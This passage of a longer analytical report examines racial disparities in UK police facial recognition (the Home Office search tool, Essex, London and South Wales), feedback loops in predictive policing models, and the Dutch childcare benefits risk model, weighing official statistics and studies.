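Overall, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The white figure amounts to roughly one search in more than 1,600, so the exact ratio should be treated with caution, but the laboratory found that the gap was far too large to be chance. Nearly all of the Black figure comes from women, and the software hardly ever confused Black men with others at this threshold, so "bias against Black people" is too crude a description. At the stricter threshold of 0.90, the software falsely matched nobody, but it missed Black people more often than white people, and white people more often than Asian people.

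The Home Office says the tool found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the threshold police used, but it doesn't say what that threshold was. In the laboratory's test, the tool reached 99 per cent only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. If the police images were of similar quality, police were using a threshold in that range, and the unequal false matches were part of everyday use. But the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, which stills from a shop's security camera often aren't.

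Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of the technology gave them fewer potential suspects, and that they successfully lobbied to use the biased one. An investigator with an unsolved robbery has an obvious reason to prefer a longer list of candidates, but the people wrongly put on it have no say in that choice.

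The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match in a retrospective search directly affects someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the unknown person in the picture. The falsely matched person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. Police guidance requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check each match, though a wrongful arrest in January 2026 involved this technology.

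The laboratory also calculated how the mix of people searched for affects who becomes a false candidate. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 per cent of the false top candidates. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested, Black women's share fell to 9 per cent, because police arrest few of them, and White men's share rose from 4 per cent to 29 per cent. The laboratory concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than algorithmic bias.

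The reweighted figures still show the software's effect, because some groups made up a larger share of the false candidates than of the arrests used in the calculation. Black women were 1 per cent of arrests but 9 per cent of false candidates, and Asian men were 7 per cent of arrests but 27 per cent of false candidates. White men were 69 per cent of arrests. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for the real database, because the test database held equal numbers of each group and the real one does not.

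The Home Office has bought a new algorithm and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. It says police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant difference between groups. This appears to be the Idemia algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same set of images for a new national matching service. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the old tool's bias only in the last days of November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complained that nobody had mentioned the bias before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

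### Why Essex Police stopped, and started again

Essex Police have used live facial recognition since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight and a threshold of 55 on its scale. In their first equality impact assessment, they promised a threshold of "0.6 or above". Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from the test of NeoFace. The same score can mean different things in different companies' software.

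The force then commissioned two tests of its own system. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past its cameras in Chelmsford. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others, by 27 per cent according to GB News (2026). Introna and Wood had expected this pattern two decades earlier.

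Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black. Two people wanted for the same offence would then face different chances of arrest, even if the system misidentified neither of them. Being easy to recognise can also be an advantage, as it is for a missing child.

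The force halted its deployments after that study. The last was on 26 August 2025, but the public did not learn of the pause until March 2026. By then the second test was complete. Testers replayed the 2022 video through the Corsight software for the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At the same threshold, the software recognised 89 per cent of participants. It again recognised Black men most often, at 94 per cent, and it recognised white men least often, at 86 per cent, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

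One likely cause of the large gap between 50.7 and 89 per cent is that the laboratory's reference photographs were good ones taken on the same day as the video, whereas a police photograph of a wanted man may be years old. The cameras, light and crowds also differed. The ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the county's committee advised the force not to discard either result and to bring the two teams together to explain the difference.

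On false matches, Essex Police say that neither study found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. This is hard to reconcile with Wilding and Booth's report of the Cambridge study. The software misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only a quarter of participants were. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". By chance, four or more of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time. Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests a disparity.

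The laboratory's false positives were just as scarce at the force's threshold and much less so below it.

| Threshold | People with a false alert | Black | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are false positive rates against a list of 180,000 faces, about 80 times the length of a typical Essex watchlist. At thresholds of 50 and below, the ethnic differences are statistically significant. At 55 they are not, but only three people had a false alert, and the laboratory says this was too few to reveal a difference. The order of the groups is the same at every threshold, and the clear disparity at 50 more likely persists at 55 than disappears.

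The laboratory called the software equitable at a threshold of 55. Under its rules, a system also passes if the differences between groups are real but inconsequential, which it judged by the College of Policing's guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. A threshold of 50 fails this test with a watchlist of 18,000, because about one innocent Black woman in 375 would set off an alert. It passes with a watchlist of 1,800, because the figure is then one in 3,750. This is a fair way to judge the risk to an individual, but it permits a system whose few mistakes nearly all affect one group.

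The two studies also gave the force reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. According to Essex Police, the Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would narrow the gap in who gets recognised. In the laboratory's figures, Black men are recognised more often than white men, by eight percentage points at 55 and five at 45. But lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 also raises the false positive rate for Black people more than sixfold. No setting of this software makes both kinds of error equal across groups, so somebody has to decide which inequality matters more.

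Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised the force not to set the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55, because a higher threshold would miss too many offenders. Lowering it to 51 would have found 1.7 per cent more people and added 0.23 per cent to the false alarms, a trade-off he thought was not necessarily worth it. The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed street deployments in April 2026. Its procedure still lets the officer who authorises a deployment lower the threshold if the intelligence justifies it.

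Corsight has since announced that the resumed deployments scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800, about six false matches would be expected. The result may be genuine, because the software now rejects poor photographs, which the force blames for its earlier false alerts, and Corsight says it has improved the algorithm. On its website, the force wrongly equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with fewer than one false alert in 57,000 faces. The 0.2 per cent figure, or one in 500, applies to the laboratory's list of 180,000, while the one in 57,000 figure applies to a list of 1,800.

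### What better software would leave unequal

Tests on the same volunteers found a wide racial gap in the Cognitec tool at a setting of 0.80 and no detectable gap in NeoFace at 0.60, so unequal errors depend on the product and its settings and are not inherent to face matching. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, took the 2023 results as evidence that developers can reduce or even eliminate racial bias. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that upgrades since the version in the national database had greatly reduced the bias. If so, updating the software could have lowered the risk to people in the database.

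Gary Marx's claim about automation fails for the national search tool at the matching stage, at least at a threshold of 0.80, because innocent people from some groups were far more likely to produce a false match. The results for NeoFace at its current threshold do not contradict the claim. Neither test measured officers' own errors for comparison.

Introna and Wood argue that surveillance is at root "founded on sorting and categorisation not on vision", so more accurate software would still sort people. The design of the tests partly supports them, because the laboratory deliberately removed other sources of inequality. It gave each group an equal share of the watchlist, told the volunteers where to walk, and left out the officers who judge each alert and decide whether to stop somebody. This is the right way to isolate the software, but even a perfect score would not show whether cameras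 are placed fairly, whether the right people are listed, or whether officers treat groups equally.

The makeup of the list also affects the errors. Most false matches link people of the same sex and ethnic group, so an innocent Black woman's risk of being falsely matched depends largely on how many Black women are on the police list. Black women made up one-sixth of the laboratory's list. If they made up one-third of a police list of the same length, her risk would roughly double with the same software. An algorithm that passes the test with a balanced list can therefore produce unequal false alerts on the street.

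A smaller omission concerns relatives. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose faces scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do. When the laboratory tested the national search tool, it did not count the twins' match as a false positive. This makes sense when comparing ethnic groups, but it excludes the kind of error that led to Shaun Thompson being stopped, since his brother was on the list.

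The regulator, the ICO, says in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that forces should routinely test for bias from the composition of watchlists as well as from the algorithm's design and training data. Essex Police do not normally record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists, on the grounds that only crime data and intelligence determine who goes on them. Without that record, nobody can use the laboratory rates to work out the actual risk to a Black or white shopper in Southend.

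## What police records show about who is scanned and stopped

Police records cover some of what laboratory tests don't cover, but they have gaps. The Metropolitan Police publish more than most forces, and their figures can be used to follow scrutiny from where cameras are placed and who is put on a watchlist to who is matched and what officers then do. South Wales Police provide the best figures on scans that an officer chooses to make.

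### Where the London cameras went

The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition three times in 2020 and 231 times in 2025. The fullest count of deployments by location comes from Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) lists 75 deployments in Westminster since 2020, 55 in Croydon, 35 in Newham and one in Barnet. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments, or 63 per cent, were in wards where the White share of residents was below the London average.

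Garbett sees this as a sign of bias in police decisions. The police say they go where the crime is. In Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, Lindsay Chiswick, the force's lead on the technology, attributes the growth in deployments "across crime hotspots" to their success.

The ward count doesn't show whether cameras were placed in those wards because of crime or because of who lives there. If 63 per cent of the relevant crime happened there, the placement matched the crime. The count also treats a ward just below the average the same as one far below it. A better test would compare wards with similar levels of crime but different populations.

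The police explanation is also incomplete. Every command area has hotspots under the force's rule, so the rule can't explain a difference as large as that between Westminster and Barnet. Someone has to decide separately how often to visit each hotspot. The rule also lets officers identify a hotspot from "operational experience as to future criminality" instead of crime data, and nobody outside the force can check that judgement.

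Arrests at the cameras could create a feedback loop by making a district look more criminal, which would lead police to place more cameras there. Police officers told Garbett that these arrests don't count towards an area's crime rate, which depends on the crimes committed there, but she was still waiting for written confirmation. Even if the officers are right, a less direct loop could remain, because police discover some offences, such as carrying drugs, only by searching people, and they record more of them where they search more.

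A district's resident population is also a poor guide to who gets scanned there. Police cameras recorded more than a million faces in Westminster in 2025 in only 34 deployments, many of them around tourist spots such as Covent Garden and Piccadilly Circus. That was about 15 per cent of the year's deployments but perhaps a third of the faces, since Big Brother Watch (2025) puts the force's total for a year at over three million. A commuter who passes the cameras twice probably counts as two faces. In South Wales, police have used the cameras at rugby internationals and at concerts by Beyoncé and Oasis, according to the Caerphilly Observer. Cardiff's census figures would be a poor guide to who was in those crowds.

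The number of faces the police scan for each arrest also varies from place to place.

| Where | Faces seen | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Metropolitan Police deployments, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Westminster, 2025 | over 1 million | 147 | about 6,800 |
| Croydon, six-month trial of fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
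| London railway trial | over 500,000 | none directly | – |

The Croydon figures are from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the railway figures are from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026), which also reports that the trial cost £320,000 and produced one false match. Visitors to the West End are presumably less likely than people in Croydon to be on a London watchlist. A camera in Croydon would therefore lead to more arrests per face scanned, but a higher rate can arise because local people offend more or because police have listed more of them, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

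Local objections seem to have had little effect. Newham's council voted in January 2023 against the police using the technology in the borough, and the police have since used it there 31 times. The force also decides which events to cover. In August 2025 it said that cameras would watch the routes to and from Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Black Caribbean culture, though not the event itself. It did not use them at the Unite the Kingdom rally that September. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, told the London Assembly that he would be nervous about "chilling effects" on protesters. It is reasonable to treat a protest differently from a street party, but the cameras may also deter some people from going to Carnival.

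### Who was on the list

The force's policy lets officers list people wanted by the courts, people subject to court orders, and offenders whom several agencies supervise together, such as sex offenders. According to the policy, officers build each list no more than 24 hours before a deployment. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes the lists as "bespoke".

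The Metropolitan Police's own log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), makes it hard to believe that each watchlist is tailored to its district. The first four entries, for Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith on 6 and 8 January, show watchlists of 16,843, 16,834, 16,846 and 16,844 names. Lists of the same length can hold different people, but four lists tailored to four districts are unlikely to be within 12 names of one another. The figures fit better with Garbett's explanation that officers keep adding names to one base list.

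Because police use a single list for all of London, they look for a man from Ilford in Hammersmith too. An innocent person who resembles him, as Shaun Thompson resembles his brother, risks a false alert at every deployment he passes. Any bias in the list therefore applies across the city, and moving the vans won't remove it.

The lists also include children. Garbett cites reporting by Liberty Investigates that some were as young as 12 and that the lists included an average of 105 people under 18 each. She infers that thousands of children may have been listed overall. That doesn't follow, because the same child can be on more than one list. If the lists hardly change, the true number could be in the hundreds.

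The policy also provides for missing people, but officers told Garbett in 2026 that there were none on the lists.

She also points out that courts made many of the listed orders before live facial recognition was common. A judge who banned a man from certain places back then probably didn't expect cameras to pick him out on his way to the shops, but the same order now exposes him to that scrutiny.

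### Alerts, true and false

False facial recognition alerts are now rare. South Wales Police had thousands at the 2017 Champions League final and none in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. In London, false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025, according to the South West Londoner.

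The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, fewer than one for every 300,000 faces scanned, but eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. In its annual report, which Garbett quotes, the force dismisses the eight-in-ten figure because of the "very small sample size" and says that no imbalance was statistically significant.

Ten is a small sample, and whether eight out of ten is significant depends on how many of the ten one would expect to be Black. If false alerts fell evenly and a quarter of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about once in 2,400 times. If 40 per cent were Black, it would happen about once in 80 times. Chance is a plausible explanation only if one would expect about half of the ten to be Black.

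That is possible even with fair software, if police choices about where to put cameras and whom to put on the watchlist have made both the passers-by and the watchlist disproportionately Black. The ten alerts can't show which explanation is right, but they are poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

False alerts affect few people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, which leaves at most six mistaken stops in a year. When Fussey and Murray watched the trials, officers stopped the wrong person 14 times in six deployments. Far more people now come under scrutiny through correct alerts than through false ones.

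### What happened after an alert

The software produced 2,077 alerts that year and the police made 962 arrests, so fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

Garbett reports 1,130 arrests in 2025 and says that police stopped another 925 Londoners without taking further action. Judging from the log, probably few of the 925 were mistaken identities. The first four deployments of 2026 produced 33 alerts, of which officers confirmed 32 as correct. Fifteen alerts led to arrests, four to other outcomes and 14 to no action, so at least 13 of the 14 "no action" alerts identified the right person. Some of these people may have been complying with a court order. The log also assigns one outcome to each alert, so "no action" could include people whom officers never stopped. If Garbett's figure comes from that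 category, police made at most 925 stops that led to no action.

The two sides also describe the arrests differently. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) emphasises that over a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Garbett emphasises that theft and related offences were the most common reason, followed by breaches of orders and bail, and that the annual report lists no arrests for terrorism. Both descriptions can be accurate. By September 2025 the force had made over 1,400 arrests in total using the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people had been charged or cautioned. That counts in favour of the watchlists, though it doesn't show who was missing from them.

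### Phone scans in South Wales

Records of officer-initiated facial recognition are the closest modern equivalent to Norris and Armstrong's count of whom camera operators followed, because an officer chooses each person to scan.

Big Brother Watch obtained South Wales Police's figures for 2025 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the *Guardian* published them on 15 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. Ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of the people scanned, compared with about 7 per cent of residents and 11 per cent of people arrested.

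An odds ratio expresses the gap as one number. For the comparison with residents it is:

(0.24 / 0.76) ÷ (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 4.2

Officers therefore scanned minority residents about 4.2 times as often per head as white residents, assuming that everyone they scanned lived in the area. Using arrests instead of residents as the baseline (0.11 / 0.89) gives a ratio of 2.6.

The force replied that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" but that the number of searches was still small. The small number matters less than the force implies. About 65 of the 271 people scanned, or 24 per cent, belonged to an ethnic minority, and the margin of error runs from about 19 to 29 per cent. Across that range, the odds ratio is roughly 3 to 5.5 when compared with residents and 1.9 to 3.4 when compared with arrests. If officers had scanned people in proportion to arrests, about 30 of the 271 would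 have belonged to an ethnic minority. Chance doesn't explain a gap of that size. Big Brother Watch had earlier said that data from the force's trial of the app showed the same disproportion.

Choosing the comparison population is a harder problem. Some residents, such as the very old, seldom meet a police officer. If minority residents are younger on average, or more often in the centre of Cardiff on a Saturday night, police will encounter more of them even without bias. Officers can also scan people visiting Cardiff and Swansea from elsewhere. The 4.2 figure could therefore overstate the bias.

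The comparison with arrests deals with part of this, because it starts from people the police have already dealt with. But arrests depend on police decisions. In South Wales, police searched Black people at a rate of 32.8 per 1,000 and white people at 4.7 per 1,000, according to IWA's *Anti-racist policy, racist reality* (2025), an article from a Welsh think tank. Searches lead to arrests, so a group that police search seven times as often will have more of its offences discovered. (Those rates also use residents as the comparison population, so they share some of its faults.)

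The two odds ratios differ because minorities' share of arrests is itself 1.6 times what their share of residents would predict, and 1.6 × 2.6 is about 4.2. Comparing scans with arrests, which gives 2.6, treats that disparity in arrests as justified. The 2.6 is the fairer figure if the disparity reflects a difference in offending, but it leaves out some of the bias if the disparity reflects where police look.

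Arrests are also the wrong comparison for many of the scans, because only a little over half were of people suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. The next most common reason was a risk that people would harm themselves or others. About one in ten scans was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the app about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died.

The mix of reasons for the scans could change the result considerably. If 60 per cent of the scans concerned crime, and minorities made up 7 per cent of the rest, as they do of the population, then they made up 35 per cent of the crime-related scans. That is a much wider gap than the overall figure implies. If minorities instead made up 11 per cent of the crime-related scans, matching their share of arrests, they would have made up about 44 per cent of the others. That seems high, though visitors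 with little English and no documents might account for some of it. Breaking down the 271 scans by both ethnicity and reason would help settle this, but the groups would be small. For example, if the 14 children resembled the rest, only three would belong to a minority.

The people scanned should be compared with everyone whom officers met and could not identify, since the app is mainly meant for them. No force routinely counts these encounters, and the count would not be wholly neutral because it would depend on whom officers believed. If an officer accepted the name one man gave but doubted another's, only the second man would count as unidentified.

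The outcomes partly support the force's use of the app. When it found a match, officers made an arrest in 48 per cent of cases and took no further action in a third, so they often had good reason to identify the person. Comparing those rates by ethnicity would be an outcome test, with the usual weakness that a group's average can hide how much suspicion officers required before scanning someone.

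Despite these reservations, a 2.6-fold disparity that remains after allowing for arrests is strong evidence that officers choose people unevenly for scans, though it is weaker evidence of why. Neither the software's accuracy nor the watchlist can explain the disparity, because the officer points the phone at someone before the software compares anything.

### What inspectors and auditors checked

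British police make far more retrospective searches than phone scans. South Wales Police ran 1,727 searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24 and the Metropolitan Police 31,078, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face-comparison software, gives a figure of 291,341 UK police searches, about a year's worth at the known monthly rate.

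After the laboratory found racial bias in the search tool, the government asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how police used it. The summary of *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that police were "confident" that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias.

The inspectors were less confident in retrospective facial recognition (RFR). The *Guardian* reported their findings on 12 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the main ones. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users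 also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.

This matters for equality because the defence of the biased tool was that a human would catch its mistakes. If the software produces more false candidates from some ethnic minorities and investigators skip the checks, those groups will suffer more wrongful arrests even if investigators treat every candidate alike. The inspectors wrote "some" and "a small number" rather than giving a rate, so their words don't show how many people this has affected.

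They also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. People in those photographs can still wrongly come up as possible matches, and groups whose members are more often arrested but not convicted will have more such photographs on file.

Auditors from the ICO, the data protection regulator, checked whether police forces complied with data protection law. They made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). In August 2026 the ICO urged police to follow its recommendations on managing data (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

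The ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* (2025) gives South Wales Police's retrospective searches a "high" rating, meaning that the auditors found only limited scope for improvement. In the same year, officers in South Wales were using their phones to scan minorities at more than twice the rate that arrests would predict. Both findings can be true because they concern different tools, and a force can store, secure and delete its images properly while its officers choose unevenly whom to photograph.

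### What the records leave out

Police don't have to record a stop that leads to no action. Garbett asked the Mayor of London whether people stopped because of an alert could have a record of it, for example to explain to an employer why they were late. The Mayor replied that police needn't make a record when they stop and speak to someone, even if facial recognition prompted the stop. The log can list both a long questioning and a ten-second apology as "no action". The public knows the details of Thompson's stop because he went to court.

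Hammersmith and Fulham council said in September 2025 that it was adding live facial recognition to 20 of its own cameras. Garbett notes that the Metropolitan Police's data doesn't include them.

Police records also omit people who stay away from the cameras. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel found that younger people and those from Asian, Black and mixed ethnic groups were much more likely to say they would avoid events with live facial recognition. If they do, the cameras will scan fewer of them, and the records will look more equal because some people stayed away.

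The largest gap is the ethnicity of the people scanned. The Metropolitan Police's log has columns for the watchlist, threshold, alerts and arrests, but not for ethnicity. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, an official log from the ferry port of Holyhead, doesn't record ethnicity either. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, with 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny, but these totals don't show whether any of the nine people wrongly flagged were Aboriginal. Aboriginal advocates and the state's privacy watchdog complained that the consultation on the technology was rushed, Burt (2026) reports in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*.

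This gap exists partly because the deletion rule that protects passers-by also prevents the police from going back to count people by group. The police shouldn't keep three million faces to find out. A researcher could instead stand beside the van and estimate the make-up of a sample of the crowd, much as Williams's colleague did on ordinary streets, without storing anyone's picture.

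## Scoring databases: feedback models and audits of welfare and police systems

The Metropolitan Police give each part of London a score based on its past crime and send cameras to places that score highly. Welfare agencies have scored people in much the same way, using software that estimates how likely each claimant's file is to contain fraud or a mistake. Officials then investigate the claimants with the highest scores.

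Rotterdam chose people this way from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, obtained the city's model and worked out how it produced a score. The city labelled people it had already investigated "fraud" or "no fraud". Software looked for patterns that separated the two groups and expressed them as 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and together they gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1. In an average year the city investigated the 1,000 highest scorers among about 30,000 recipients. It retrained the model every year on data that included the results of these investigations.

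People under investigation could have to hand over bank statements or undergo a home visit in which officials reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

The labels are the weak point in this process because a city learns whether a file is in order only if somebody checks it, and the model's ranking determines many of the checks. If the model rarely picks a certain kind of person, the city collects little evidence about whether it should pick them more often.

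### How a small difference in records grows

Suppose a northern and a southern district have exactly the same amount of crime, and an officer who patrols either one has an even chance of finding an offence that day. The police start with 11 recorded offences in the north and 10 in the south, and every morning they send their only officer to the district with more records. He goes north on the first day and, whatever he finds, the north still has more records, so he goes there every day. After 100 days the north has about 61 recorded offences and the south still has 10. The records now show about six times as much crime in the north, and this error will persist because the officer never patrols the south.

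In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyse a gentler rule for assigning patrols. Their model is an urn that holds one ball for each recorded offence, coloured by district. Every day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds an offence, they add another ball of that colour. If there are two districts and one has 60 per cent of the records, it gets about 60 per cent of the patrols, and the other still gets some.

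Even under this rule, the police never learn that the districts are equal. The north's share of the balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution (a probability curve for proportions) whose shape depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. If the north starts with 11 of the 21 balls, its final share averages 52 per cent, but anything from about a third to nearly three-quarters would be unsurprising.

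If one district has more crime, its share doesn't settle at a fair level at all. Let districts A and B have *a* and *b* balls, and let an officer's chance of finding an offence there be λ_A and λ_B. The odds that the next new ball belongs to A are:

(a / b) × (λ_A / λ_B)

If A has more crime, these odds are always higher than the current ratio of *a* to *b*, so A's share tends to keep rising until it reaches 100 per cent. With crime rates of 11 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, a fair split of patrols would be about 52 to 48, but every patrol eventually goes to A.

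Reaching that long-run result can take an extremely long time. By the same formula, if both districts start with 100 records, the one with slightly less crime will still be getting about 35 per cent of the patrols when the police hold 150,000 records. For small differences in crime, the proof describes the direction in which patrols drift more than an outcome that would occur within a police chief's lifetime.

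Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the offences that patrols find. If an officer spends 90 per cent of his days in the north, the police discard 90 per cent of the offences he finds there and 10 per cent of those he finds in the south. If crime is equal in both areas, this leaves the same number from each. In their simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true ratio. When they filtered the data for PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, in the same way, its forecasts also moved close to that ratio but stayed noisy.

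The correction works only if the police sometimes visit both districts, so it can't help a force that always patrols the district with the most records. It also assumes that officers find offences in proportion to how many there are. If officers in the north search more people per hour, they will find more of the offences there, and the corrected model will overestimate the north's crime relative to the other district's.

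Offences reported by the public contribute less to the feedback loop, because they enter the records wherever officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues conclude that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. In their example of two Oakland districts, a fair split would give one district 57 per cent of the patrols. If the police count only what patrols discover, that district ends up with all of them. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula gives it 60 per cent. The strength of the loop in a real system therefore depends heavily on how many of its records come from patrols rather than the public.

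### A simulation in Oakland and an experiment in Los Angeles

PredPol treats crimes rather like earthquakes, in that each one temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran its published algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime and compared the forecasts with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. The estimate showed drug use throughout much of the city, but the algorithm repeatedly sent simulated patrols to the same neighbourhoods and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes found by the simulated patrols to the records, the forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

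Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This only partly answers the objection. Few people call the police about a neighbour smoking cannabis, so a "report" of drug use usually exists because an officer found the drugs, whereas a burglary report usually comes from the victim.

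The main evidence on the other side came from a trial in Los Angeles. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time. Each day was randomly assigned to use boxes chosen by either a PredPol-type algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 per cent against 14.9.

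This randomised experiment is evidence against the idea that the software made Los Angeles policing more racially skewed than it already was. It is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because the comparison would show no difference if analysts and the algorithm both sent officers to the same minority districts. The forecasts also covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves.

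The daily switching also makes a feedback loop hard to detect. Such a loop builds up in the records over months, and the analysts and the algorithm used records from the same divisions. Any distortion that began on algorithm days could have influenced the analysts' maps too, so it would not have appeared as a difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for forecasts based on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

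The Los Angeles police also scored people, and the feedback loop was built into their formula. The American sociologist Sarah Brayne, who observed and interviewed the department's staff over two and a half years, described the system in *Big Data Surveillance* (2017). A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. Every contact with the police added one point. Officers received the names of high scorers and looked for reasons to stop them, and each stop produced a card that raised the person's score.

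A man could therefore move up the list just by being where officers could find him, much as past detention was grounds for attention on the Xinjiang platform. Brayne's fieldwork is strong evidence that the rule existed and that officers followed it, but it doesn't show how many people stayed on the list only because of their contacts with police. The department dropped the programme in 2019, after its inspector general found that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently.

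### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The demands for repayment put families into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

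Applications were selected in part by a risk model, which scored them so that officials could check the high scorers by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* says the model used nationality as a risk factor. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the benefits office had no information on ethnicity and had not selected people by surname or place of birth. Both statements can be true, because nationality is recorded separately from those details. But a model that scores nationality will pick out many of the same people as one that scores ethnicity, surname or place of birth.

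The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, measured the effect in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, using the tax authority's data on everyone who received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table shows how many times as often people of foreign origin experienced each kind of treatment as people of Dutch origin did.

| Treatment | 2014 | 2018 |
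|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigations aimed at childcare providers | 16.1 | programme ended |
| Selection by the risk model | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Selection because the benefit was high | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 7.0 | 5.1 |

The tax authority refused personal repayment plans to people given the last label and demanded the full sum even from those who couldn't pay.

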